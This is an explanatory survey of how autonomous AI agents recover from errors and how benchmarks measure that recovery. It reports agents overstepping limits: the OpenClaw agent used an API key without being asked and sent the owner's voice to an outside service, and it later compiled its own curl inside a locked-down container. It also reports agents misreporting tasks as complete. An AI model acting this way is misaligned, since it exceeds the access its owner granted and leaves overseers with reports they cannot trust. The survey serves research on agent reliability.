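# Error recovery in autonomous AI agents: whether it shows agency, and how the completion of long tasks is measured

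## How an autonomous agent works, and the case of the voice message

An AI agent, as software developers use the term, is a language model running in a loop with tools. A person sets a goal, such as repairing a program or booking a flight, and the agent takes one action after another, using the result of each to choose the next, until it stops or runs out of time. Agents make many mistakes, such as clicking the wrong field, misreading a file, or calling a program that isn't installed, but they also recover from many of them without help. Engineers want to know how often this happens because an agent that gets stuck at its first mistake will rarely finish a long job. Philosophers and some AI researchers ask whether such recovery amounts to agency, the property of being the source of goal-directed action, which calling the software an "agent" does not settle.

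### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), everything it does depends on its context window, the limited amount of text, and in many models images, that it can take in at one time. The model itself keeps no memory from one call to the next, so a fact about the job so far can influence the next step only if it is put in the context window again.

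A model on its own can only write text, so it acts through tool calls. It writes a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a program and the file to run it on. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on using agents to design and make rockets, describes the usual cycle, in which the agent passes the user's instructions to the model, runs any necessary tool calls, appends the outputs to the conversation, and repeats until a stopping condition holds. In the ReAct method, which *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) credits with formalising this cycle, the model alternates between written reasoning and action. Often the agent also decides when to stop. Under the working definition OpenAI gives developers, an agent can decide for itself that it has met its objective.

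The harness is the software around the model (some authors call it a "scaffold", and a few use the two words for different layers). According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what input the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, when a check runs and when the run may end. It also determines what happens after a failure, so some of what looks like clever recovery may be retry code that a programmer wrote beforehand. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

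Harnesses usually also keep a log. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists recording every step among a harness's duties. A trace is the time-ordered record of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations in one run, and any investigation of how the agent recovered from an error has to start with it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the kinds of action that earned high rewards more likely. If the task is to write code that passes a set of tests, a model that hits an error earns the reward only if it fixes the error and passes. This training can therefore strengthen habits of recovery that nobody spelled out as rules. It normally happens before the agent goes to work, and the weights then stay fixed during a run.

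### The loop in symbols

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, a study of errors in agents that use computers and websites, write the loop in a compact form. Let $g$ be the goal and $o_0$ the first thing the agent observes. At step $i$ the agent records some reasoning $r_i$ (if the system keeps it), takes an action $a_i$ and receives an observation $o_i$. The trace after $t$ steps is

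$$\tau_{\le t} = \big(o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_t, a_t, o_t)\big)$$

and the agent chooses its next action according to

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t}).$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a goal and a trace, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next action. The sign $\sim$ means that the agent draws its action from that distribution.

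Now suppose the last action was a command to start some program, and the observation reads "command not found". The same formula applies. The error message is now the newest item in the trace, and the policy takes it into account when assigning probabilities to next actions, so the agent needs no alarm or separate repair routine. If training has made installing the program or switching to a different one likely after such a message, the agent will probably do one of those things. A poorer policy might put most of its probability on the same command, and the agent would keep repeating it. Two runs that reach the same error can also continue differently, because each samples its next action separately.

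The agent's weights do not change during the run, so whatever it gains from the error is stored only in the trace. *RocketSmith* lists summarising or removing earlier turns among the jobs of a harness, which does this to keep the text within the context window. A lesson that is dropped from the text can no longer influence the next action. The formula is also neutral on the philosophical dispute, because it fits both a system that plans and one that merely reacts, provided that each one's next action depends on the goal and the record.

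### Errors, failures and self-recovery

The difference between an error and a failure matters for agents, though people often use the words interchangeably. Duan and colleagues define an error as an incorrect state of the system that may lead to failure. An agent fails when its run ends without the task done. In one of their traces, an agent looking up a flight on the website of the airline Delta made an error that did not end the run. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopened the Delta site and resumed the query. The error added several steps but did no further damage.

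Self-recovery means that an agent removes an error through its own later reasoning and actions, without additional outside help. Its built-in retry mechanisms count as its own actions. The definition covers only local errors, so an agent can recover from every local error in a run and still fail the task, for example because it misread the assignment and never corrected this.

An agent can also recover without noticing that anything was wrong. Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that has already established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, yet keeps switching between the two pages without learning anything new. Eventually it picks the right product, but the trace never shows it diagnosing the loop. Duan and colleagues count this as self-recovery and annotate recognition separately. This is a sensible choice for measurement, since a reader can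 check in the trace whether the obstruction went away. But a count of recoveries alone is weak evidence that the agent understood what had gone wrong.

### The voice message

An often-told example of an agent getting past an obstacle comes from Peter Steinberger, the Austrian programmer who created OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became hugely popular in early 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, reports that he spent 13 years building a PDF software company and then built the agent's first prototype in one hour. Steinberger describes the incident in Lex Fridman Podcast's *OpenClaw*, a long interview from the weeks when the project took off.

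In November 2025 Steinberger wanted to talk to his computer from his phone, so he wrote a simple program to connect the messaging service WhatsApp to Claude Code. When a message came in, the program passed it to Claude Code on the command line and sent the text reply back to WhatsApp. He added support for images in a few more hours. Then he went to Marrakesh for a birthday trip, where the internet was shaky but WhatsApp kept working, and he used the prototype constantly to translate things and find places.

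While walking around the city, he sent the prototype a voice message without thinking, asking about a restaurant. When the typing indicator appeared, he remembered that the prototype handled only text and images. It answered anyway, after about ten seconds, he said in TBPN's *Full Interview* (2026), an appearance on a technology talk show.

Steinberger asked the agent how it had done that, and he recalls roughly this reply. The message contained only a file whose name had no extension to show its type. The agent inspected the header, the opening bytes, which identify the format in many files, and found that the file was Opus, a compressed audio format. It converted the file with ffmpeg, a free program for audio and video. It then turned to Whisper, a transcription program from OpenAI, but the machine did not have it installed. The agent found a key for OpenAI's online services, sent the audio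 to OpenAI with curl, a program for transferring data over the web, and used the text it got back to answer the question.

The individual steps are common. OpenAI's public documentation page *Speech to text* shows the kind of curl request the agent needed, with a slot for the key. OpenAI's *Developer quickstart* tells programmers to store the key as an environment variable, a named setting that programs started from the same session can read. A model trained on public text has very likely processed many examples of both. But nobody had laid out this chain of steps for this case. The chain was possible because the model could do more than exchange messages through Steinberger's thin relay. The harness behind the relay gave it a command line on a machine that already had a converter, web access and a key. In *Openai Whisper Api*, Steinberger now offers the same route as a ready-made add-on,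 a short script that sends an audio file to OpenAI with curl.

He explains this by saying that a model has to get good at solving problems in general to get really good at coding, and that the skill then carries over to other things. He may be right, but one voice message isn't enough evidence to show it.

### What kind of evidence this is

The story describes a single run, and Steinberger, who tells it, built the product. He doesn't say how often the agent got stuck on something unfamiliar. People who use an agent all day see many runs and retell the astonishing ones. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he mentions a less flattering case in which all his automated attempts to move part of another project to the programming language Rust failed. Four or five months later he tried the language Zig instead, and an agent left to run for about six hours got it nearly right. The voice message shows that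 an agent built on a late-2025 model (Claude Opus 4.5, according to an interview transcript on the site Versolexis) could do this once, but not how often it would succeed.

A further weakness is that the list of steps comes from the agent's reply and not from the trace. A model's account of what it did is also generated text. It can be accurate, especially if the commands are still in the context window, but nothing guarantees that. *What makes a harness a harness* treats the gap between what an agent claims and the real state of things as common enough to need ordinary code that checks for it. Here, the agent's fitting answer to a spoken question is an indirect check, since it must have got the words from somewhere. But its retelling is the only evidence for the order of events and the reasons behind them.

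The retellings differ on why the agent did not use Whisper. On TBPN, Whisper was missing and there was "an install error". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Steinberger mentions no such error. He says Whisper was not installed and calls the agent clever for avoiding it, since downloading a model would have been too slow. In *OpenClaw And The Future Of Personal AI Agents* (2026), an interview by the start-up investor Y Combinator, he says outright that the agent chose not to install Whisper because the download would have taken minutes and he is impatient. The unlabelled file was an obstacle left by an unfinished program, not the agent's error. Trying another route after a failed install is a plain case of recovery after a failed step. Skipping the install to spare the user a wait would be a choice made in advance, after considering the delay, and would be stronger evidence of agency. But Steinberger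 gives that reason in his own commentary, and it does not appear in the reply he attributes to the agent. The trace, with its recorded reasoning, could have helped establish which account is right.

Nobody had told the agent to use the key. To answer a request about a restaurant, it used a credential that can run up charges for its owner and sent a recording of the owner's voice to an outside company. Critics called this a security risk. Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger* (2026), which summarizes an interview with OpenAI, reports Steinberger's reply that he had put the key in the environment "exactly for that reason". So he had allowed access in general, though he had not asked for this particular use. An owner who kept a key on the machine for some other purpose might have objected.

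Stellar Moments also reports that when Steinberger later moved the agent into a container, a closed-off environment with almost no programs, the model used a C compiler to build a crude version of curl. The program was missing as a by-product of a safety measure. A policy given only a goal and a trace may be unable to distinguish a tool that is missing by accident from one that is missing on purpose, unless its training or instructions mark the difference.

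The case raises two questions. The first is about agency. A system that works around a missing program may be pursuing a goal in a demanding sense, or it may be trying likely next steps until one works. The second is how to measure whether agents can work around problems reliably on tasks that take a skilled person hours or days, where an agent may meet dozens of obstacles in a single run and has to get past nearly all of them.

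## How an agent gets past an error, step by step

A recovery like the one in Marrakesh is easier to study as a sequence of stages than as a single clever act. The agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, choose another step, carry it out, and check that the obstacle is gone. Agents sometimes skip a stage and still recover, as when one repeats a failed download without asking why it failed. Separating the stages is most useful when recovery fails. Kraishan (2026) points out in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that ordinary scoring gives the same mark to an agent that never saw a problem and to one that saw it but couldn't get around it, although the two need different fixes.

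### Noticing that something is wrong

An agent can respond only to what reaches its context window. Error messages appear there, and they can change the agent's next action even though the model's weights stay fixed, because the model's input has changed. Programming forums and logs contain many error messages followed by fixes, so a model trained to continue such text is likely to write a fix too.

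Silent errors, which produce no message, are harder for the same reason. If a tool returns a wrong price in the right format, the context looks much as it would after a correct answer, and the model chooses its next action based on that context. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested an extreme case with pairs of simulated situations in which a request timed out. The service had carried out the request in one situation of each pair but not in the other, and the agent got identical messages in both. Its first action was the same in 87% of the pairs. When the same situation was run twice, the first action matched 82% of the time, so the hidden difference had no visible effect.

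Most silent errors leave some clue in the content. Kraishan placed a layer of code between six models and their tools that spoiled one tool call per run. Three of the faults produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message, but in only 58.8% of runs with a corrupted value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked, so some of the apparent catches may be false alarms. An agent only has to read an error message, but to catch a corrupted value it has to compare the value with something it already knows, such as that a car's fuel level can't exceed the size of its tank. Kraishan also told one pair of models to check every tool result, which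 made no clear difference.

### Finding the cause

An error message often gives the cause of the error. When it doesn't, the agent has to look back through the trace of its earlier steps, and the relevant part may be gone. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed runs of agents that operate desktop programs. For 78.1% of the errors, the first visible sign came three or more steps after the mistake, and the median gap was 17 steps. The agents kept only the 20 latest screenshots in context, so the one showing the mistake could already be gone. In one run, the model Kimi-K3 had to place a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3 and built on that mistake until step 43, when it falsely reported the job complete. Hu and colleagues also had six agents take over failed runs midway without a warning. None of them noticed the inherited error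 more than 44% of the time.

Evidence that stays in the context can go unused as well. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 68 of them, something in the trace contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and agents acted on it in only 7. (The sample contains no successful runs, so it can show how recovery breaks down but not how often.)

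Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Turner in the company chat. It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two of the observations it had received showed what had gone wrong.

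### Choosing another step

Once the agent has diagnosed the error, correctly or not, it needs an alternative. It can draw on the tools listed in its context and on habits learned in training for similar problems. It may fail by getting stuck on one tool. Depending on the type of fault, 12.5% to 22.2% of Kraishan's faulted runs went on to include at least three consecutive calls to the same tool. The agents usually varied the arguments, and they repeated an identical call in under 2% of runs.

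An agent can also try a new action that is still based on the old mistake. Wang and colleagues found that the agent responded to the trouble in 34 of their failed runs, usually with a new plan or a retry, but never fully removed the wrong belief or state. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had led it into a loop, and the loop came back in a different form.

An agent that changes course more often after a fault does not necessarily recognise more problems. Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before acting with plainer models from the same families. After a fault, the reasoning models changed their next action more often, by 10.4 percentage points, but treated fewer results as problems, by 9.3 percentage points. They did not reach the right end state more often. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule about reasoning models, but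 they show that counting changed plans is a poor way to measure how often a model diagnoses a problem correctly.

### Carrying it out and checking

The corrective step is an ordinary tool call, so it can fail like any other or cause new damage. It can also repair only what is visible. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, give the example of a hidden configuration file that changes while the screen stays the same. They therefore apply a stricter test to agents that try to get back to an earlier state. Let $s_t$ be the faulty state, $f(s_t)$ the state after the attempted repair, and $s_{t-d}$ the good state $d$ steps back. The repair counts only if the action $a_{t-d}$, which originally followed the good state, has its original effect again:

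$$\mathcal{T}(f(s_t), a_{t-d}) = s_{t-d+1}.$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the environment's rule for turning a state and an action into the next state. In practice, Bang and colleagues replay all the remaining actions of a successful run and check whether the task still succeeds. They also compare what is on the screen.

During a task, an agent usually has no such recording to replay. It relies on the next observation and whatever tests it decides to run, and it may treat the absence of an error message as success. It may also notice a problem and still approve the result. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, a verifying agent remarked that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

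### Four kinds of recovery

The simplest way to recover from an error is to repeat the action. If a request fails because a web server is temporarily overloaded, for example, the agent can wait a few seconds and send it again. The agent only has to guess that the problem is temporary, but retrying does not help if the cause persists.

An agent can also return to an earlier state. If it has garbled a file, it can restore the last good version and continue from there. Software outside the model can do this by resetting the environment, or the model can undo its own steps with mouse and keyboard. Bang and colleagues found that agents seldom did so unprompted, but the success rate rose more than tenfold when a model was explicitly assigned to restore a given state.

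An agent can sometimes get past an error by switching to another method without fixing what failed. For example, if it finds no transcription program on the machine, it can send the audio to an online service. It can also keep the same method and convert an input or output, such as by turning an Opus file into a format that the next program accepts, or by rewriting a request because a service has renamed one of its fields. Steinberger's prototype did both. Either approach requires more knowledge than a retry, because the agent has to know what else could do the job or what form the next program expects.

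### From ReAct to AgentRewind

In ReAct (2023), which alternates reasoning and action, the agent receives an error as another observation and continues from its current state. Reflexion (2023) added a way to learn between attempts, in which the agent writes itself a lesson after a failure and can use it the next time. Kraishan notes that this assumes the agent already knows there was a problem. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentRewind* that lessons from earlier attempts can improve the next one but give little help in the middle of a run, when the agent may already have deleted a file or corrupted a database.

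AgentRewind, published in August 2026, lets an agent return to an earlier point in a run. Each time the model makes a decision, the system stores a checkpoint $d_t = (c_t, s_t)$, which pairs the context $c_t$ at step $t$ with the state $s_t$ of the agent's working directory. The model gets two extra tools. One lists earlier checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each. The other lets the model pick a checkpoint to return to and write a note about the attempt it is abandoning, such as which hypotheses turned out false and what to try instead. The system then restores the files to that checkpoint, removes everything after it from the context, and adds the note along with those from any earlier rewinds.

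In one test, GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, had to repair a software library for astronomical images and build a catalogue of test files. Six of the files were deliberately damaged and had to stay unchanged. The agent ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six with valid images. When it carried on from there, it made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. When it started over after each failure, it got the originals back but lost the finished repairs, and 26 restarts produced no complete solution. With AgentRewind, it went back to before the catalogue step, kept the repairs, and reran the program in the right mode.

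That task belongs to MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments that Zhuang and colleagues adapted from five existing benchmarks (standard collections of test tasks). Each assignment has between 5 and 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. When the agent submits its work, it learns only about the first requirement it has not met. The requirements can interfere with each other. In one assignment, the agent must purge leaked passwords from a project's history and rescue colleagues' lost work, but if it purges first, the work can no longer be recovered. A run succeeds when all requirements are met at once and fails when five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement.

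Zhuang and colleagues compared four ways of going on after a rejected submission, with three runs of each:

| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Carry on, with a monitor that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start over, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

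On MettleBench, AgentRewind's gain over the best alternative is thus 9.8 points for the larger model and 8.1 for the smaller. The benchmark suits the method because its tasks are full of operations that the usual tools can't undo. Its checker also reports every failure, so the agent has to notice much less on its own. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks written by another team, AgentRewind completed 83.1% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for carrying on.

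The gain depends on both the restored files and the notes. Without the restored files, GPT-5.4's success on MettleBench fell to 43.9%, and without the notes to 51.2%, both worse than simply carrying on. The importance of the notes fits Wang and colleagues' finding that in 56 of their 95 failed runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping. In those runs, an agent that went back without learning anything would have made the same mistake again.

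### Actions that nobody can take back

AgentRewind restores files in a working directory. It can't recall an email or cancel a payment, because these affect people and machines outside its control. At best the agent can compensate, for example by refunding a charge, but a refund is a new action that can also fail. Going back can make things worse. If an agent pays a bill and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, the restored context no longer shows that it has paid, and it may pay again. Wang and colleagues report that other researchers have demonstrated such double payments in existing systems.

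Retries carry a similar danger, even without rewinding. Suppose an agent asks a service to charge a customer, the service does so, and the network loses the confirmation. The agent gets a timeout, just as it would if the charge had failed. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated such losses with two small Llama models and retry code that sent a failed call again up to three times. The retries duplicated an effect in 53.33% of trials.

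Stronger models handle this fault well when they control the retry themselves. Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email, software releases and other work. After a lost confirmation, the six strongest models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying, and they duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. But when the original request was slow and took effect after the timeout, the same models produced duplicates in 56% of runs. Typically, the agent checked, found nothing and retried, and then the original request also went through.

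Li proves that checking for the result cannot solve this problem if the service has no way to recognise a repeated request. Suppose a request times out at time $t_0$. In one possible world the service never carries it out, and in another it does so after a delay $\delta$. An agent that reliably finishes the job in the first world must resend the request by some time $t_0 + T$. If $\delta > T + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the time a completed action takes to become visible, the agent sees the same things in both worlds until it resends. It therefore also resends in the second world, where the original request is still on its way, and the customer pays twice. A known upper limit on the delay would help, because the agent could wait it out and then check, but few services publish one.

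The remedy is for the service to accept idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request per key, so a repeat with the same key does no harm. When Li let all the simulated services accept such keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or had changed the key for the retry. Agents rarely caught the duplicates afterwards, and they reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

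### What the harness does and what the model does

The harness handles part of every recovery, because a model only writes requests and ordinary code has to run them. Either the model or the harness can handle the other stages. Common client software resends a failed request several times before the model receives the error, so the same code detects the error, chooses the response and carries it out. When Li added hidden retries of this kind, which gave the model no chance to check what had happened before the code tried again, the share of runs in which every required action took effect exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

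With AgentRewind on MettleBench, the checker reports a failure, the model decides whether to go back and how far, and the system restores the files and the context. In the voice message case, if Steinberger's account is right, his relay had no code for handling audio, so the model itself chose to convert the file and use an online service.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, offer a way to measure how much the harness contributes to an agent's recovery. They gave household tasks in a text-based simulation to Qwen3-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had the harness give it an outdated observation. They then continued each run twice from the same point, once with the harness fetching a fresh observation and once without. The refresh can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also cause failure in one that would have succeeded,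 so the average gain is the rate of rescues minus the rate of harms. Xiao and colleagues then trained a small program on these paired runs to decide when to refresh, which raised success on new tasks from 70.33% to 73.33%. This gain came from the harness, since the model's weights did not change.

A harness can even supply the final answer. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs in a public collection and found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed an answer that no agent had produced.

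A recovery scripted in the harness is no evidence about the model, since the same code would have run with a different model. Likewise, the duplicates that Sah and colleagues counted after blind retries reflect the retry code more than the judgement of the Llama models. To credit a model with a recovery, an investigator has to know which actions in the trace the model chose and which came from the harness. The clearest check is to run the same model on the same fault with the retry code switched off.

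## How often agents recover on their own

The most direct way to measure recovery is to read many traces, mark every error, and count how many of them the agent removed by itself. If an agent recovers from $R$ errors and fails to recover from $N$, its recovery rate is

$$\rho = \frac{R}{R+N}.$$

Before calculating a recovery rate, researchers have to decide which runs to look at, what counts as one error, and when an error counts as resolved. Published rates range from 0% to over 90%, and much of that variation comes from these decisions.

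### Errors in ordinary runs

In October 2026 Duan and colleagues published ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 agent traces in which they marked 1,403 errors. They took the traces from existing collections and planted none of the errors. Agents working on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks such as editing spreadsheets and moving data between programs, produced 986 of the traces. These agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. The other 273 traces come from the web agent SeeAct, running on GPT-5 in August 2025.

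Two newer language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, annotated the traces independently. For each error, they noted where it began, where the agent recognised it (if the trace showed this) and what would show that the obstruction was gone. Three graduate students then checked every annotation. When the models disagreed, the students reread the whole trace and decided by discussion. They could see the models' labels while checking, so they may have accepted some they would not have chosen themselves.

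The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or about 52%. The rate was 54.8% on the desktop tasks and 32.8% on the web tasks. The web tasks also used a different model and harness, so this difference does not show that recovery is harder on websites. The web traces also lack screenshots, so annotators could confirm a recovery only from written feedback and page element details.

When agents recovered, they usually did so quickly, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. They typically recognized the error about one step after it occurred. A few recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. The medians exclude errors that remained when the run ended, so an operator can't use them to decide how long to wait before stepping in.

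The models differed a good deal. The last column below is calculated from the counts that Duan and colleagues give:

| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Recovery rate | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

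On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Sonnet 4.5 still recovered more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 20.6 percentage points. But a higher recovery rate does not always mean fewer unrecovered errors. Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unrecovered per run, because it made fewer errors. An agent's recovery rate can even fall when it learns to avoid its easy mistakes, because hard ones then make up a larger share of its errors.

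Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model with 8 billion weights, did far worse. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) examined it on two benchmarks before giving it any extra training. BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn tests calls to simulated software over several user requests, and τ²-bench tests customer service conversations under company rules. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, found an error in 83.68% of the runs. Qwen3-8B later corrected 18.74% of its faulty steps, and it corrected all of them in 14.19% of the runs that had any. On τ²-bench alone, it corrected all of them in 3.37% of such runs.

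### Does one recovery help with the next?

Duan and colleagues also asked whether an agent that has recovered once does better afterwards. They paired each error that an agent had recovered from with every error that began later in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. The agent recovered from the later error in 76.0% of pairs when both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and in 47.5% when they were of different types.

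They read this as a sign that agents reuse what they learned from the earlier recovery. That could be true, since the earlier episode is usually still in the context window. But the same pattern would appear without any learning if some types of error are simply easier than others. Suppose that each type has a fixed chance $p$ of recovery, which experience never changes. Given that the agent recovered from one error, its chance of recovering from another of the same type is

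$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = E[p] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{E[p]},$$

where $E$ is the average over errors and $\mathrm{Var}$ the variance. This is above the overall average whenever the types differ in difficulty, because an error that the agent got past is more likely to belong to an easy type. Take two equally common types, one with an 80% chance of recovery and the other with 20%. After one recovery, the agent recovers from 68% of later errors of the same type and 32% of those of the other type, although it has learned nothing.

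The counting rules have the same effect. An error that returns after a recovery counts as a new error, but repeated failed attempts to fix one error count only once. An agent that misclicks five times and corrects itself each time adds ten same-type pairs, all with a successful recovery, while an agent that gets stuck adds one unrecovered error, however long it stays stuck. An agent that keeps making the same mistake may have learned to repair it, but it clearly hasn't learned to avoid it.

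Duan and colleagues report that when two recoveries were of the same type, the later one took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of cases, compared with 52.5% when the types differed. These figures include ties, which must be common because the median recovery takes two steps, so a figure above half would be likely even without learning. The researchers also note that differences in difficulty may contribute to the results.

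Another of their experiments suggests that difficulty affects whether agents recover. They built a program, ReCoF, that predicts recovery from the task and at most the last five steps, ending with the error. Its predictions were right for 74% to 77% of the errors in a test set, depending on the model. Always predicting recovery would have been right for roughly 56% to 67%. Recovery is therefore partly predictable when the error occurs.

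A cleaner test would be to take a run in which the agent has already recovered from an error, delete that episode from its context, and check whether it handles the next error of the same type worse than when the episode is left in. If it did, the earlier recovery would be the cause of the better handling. That result would also help show whether recovery is only search.

### Recovery and finishing the task

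The same caution applies to the link between recovery and task completion. Among the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Runs with some recoveries did slightly worse than runs with none, which is not what we would expect if each recovery simply added to the chance of success.

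The groups differ in other ways, though. A run needs at least two errors to count as partly recovered, so the middle group probably contains longer and harder tasks. Easy tasks tend to produce few errors, mostly harmless ones, and would often succeed even without recovery. The figures also pool several models, and a stronger model completes more tasks for reasons unrelated to recovery.

Some unrecovered errors are task failures almost by definition. If an agent wrongly declares the job finished, the run ends and the agent has no chance to recover. Counting the error as unrecovered and the task as failed records the same event twice.

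Recovery probably affects whether an agent completes a task, since an agent that never gets out of the wrong menu can't finish a job that depends on the right one. The data fit the claim that one uncorrected error is often enough to make a task fail, but they don't show how many failed runs would have succeeded if the agent had recovered once more. To find out, researchers would have to start two runs from the same faulty state, correct the error in one of them, and compare the results.

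### Taking over a run that has already gone wrong

Some researchers replay a recorded mistake and watch what an agent does when it takes over, which gives them more control than studying natural runs. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, built GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark with 1,216 test cases of this kind. They started from about 1,500 failed OSWorld runs. In each run, experts located the step that caused the failure and repaired any unrelated mistakes before it. The software replays the run up to the mistake, continues for up to five more steps, and then lets an agent take over with the recorded history.

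Agents completed a smaller share of tasks when they took over longer after a mistake. Qwen3-VL-Plus, an Alibaba model that can read screenshots, completed 46.1% of tasks when it took over one step after the mistake and 33.5% when it took over five steps after. For GPT 5.1, the figures were 16.5% and 11.2%. Bu and colleagues also tested takeovers at step zero, but they describe these once as starting just after the mistake and once as starting before it. Errors in planning or in judging progress were much harder to recover from than misplaced clicks.

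In one comparison, pairing GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B, a model that finds the right place on the screen for each action, made it much better at repairing errors but hardly changed how often it noticed them. GPT 5.1 recognised the inherited error in 33.9% of cases alone and 34.6% with Jedi-7B. One step after the mistake, it completed 16.5% of the tasks alone and 44.2% with Jedi-7B.

CUA-Recovery, which Hu and colleagues published in October 2026, uses longer jobs and has agents take over later. It chains tasks from MyPCBench, a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, so that the result of one task becomes the input to the next. A wrong date in the first task could then spoil everything after it. The 2,250 test states come 0 to 25 steps after the mistake, and never later than the step at which the original run made it evident. Each of six agents resumed its own failed runs without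 being warned of the mistake, and could take up to 100 more steps.

The table gives the range over the six takeover points, and for comparison each agent's success on the original, shorter MyPCBench tasks started afresh:

| Agent | Noticed the error | Completed after takeover | Completed from a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% | 68.9% |
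| Kimi-K3 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% | 9.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% | 5.1% |

Kimi-K3 completed far more fresh tasks than OpenCUA-72B but noticed fewer of its own inherited errors. Each agent faced its own failures, and a strong agent's failures are probably subtler, so the two results are not fully comparable. The strong agents also supplied few of the 2,250 test states, with 69 from GPT 5.5 and 139 from Claude Opus 4.8. These were spread over six takeover points, so small differences between these agents' figures mean little.

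An agent can fail a task and still meet many of its requirements. GPT 5.5 met between 55% and 69% of the weighted requirements, depending on the takeover point. Noticing the error helped only slightly. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of individual runs succeeded when the agent recognised a problem and 12.2% when it did not. A judge model checked only the first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover for signs that the agent had noticed, so an agent that noticed the problem at its tenth step would count as unaware.

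It is also unclear what the completion figures measure. Hu and colleagues define them as success in at least one of three runs, but an appendix defines them as success in all three. The stricter definition fits the data better. One agent succeeded in more than 31% of its individual runs, whether or not it noticed the error, so its completion figure would also have to be above 31% if one success in three were enough. No agent's figure exceeds 25.5%. If the stricter definition is right, the agents are better at occasional recovery than the table suggests.

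### Separating task skill from recovery skill

An agent may fail after a fault simply because it could never do the task. To allow for this, Sah and colleagues designed UndoBench around pairs of runs. An agent attempts the same task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a planted fault. Let $C_i$ be 1 if the normal run of pair $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $F_i$ be the same for the faulted run. The recovery rate then counts only the pairs in which the agent could do the task:

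$$\text{conditional recovery rate} = \frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

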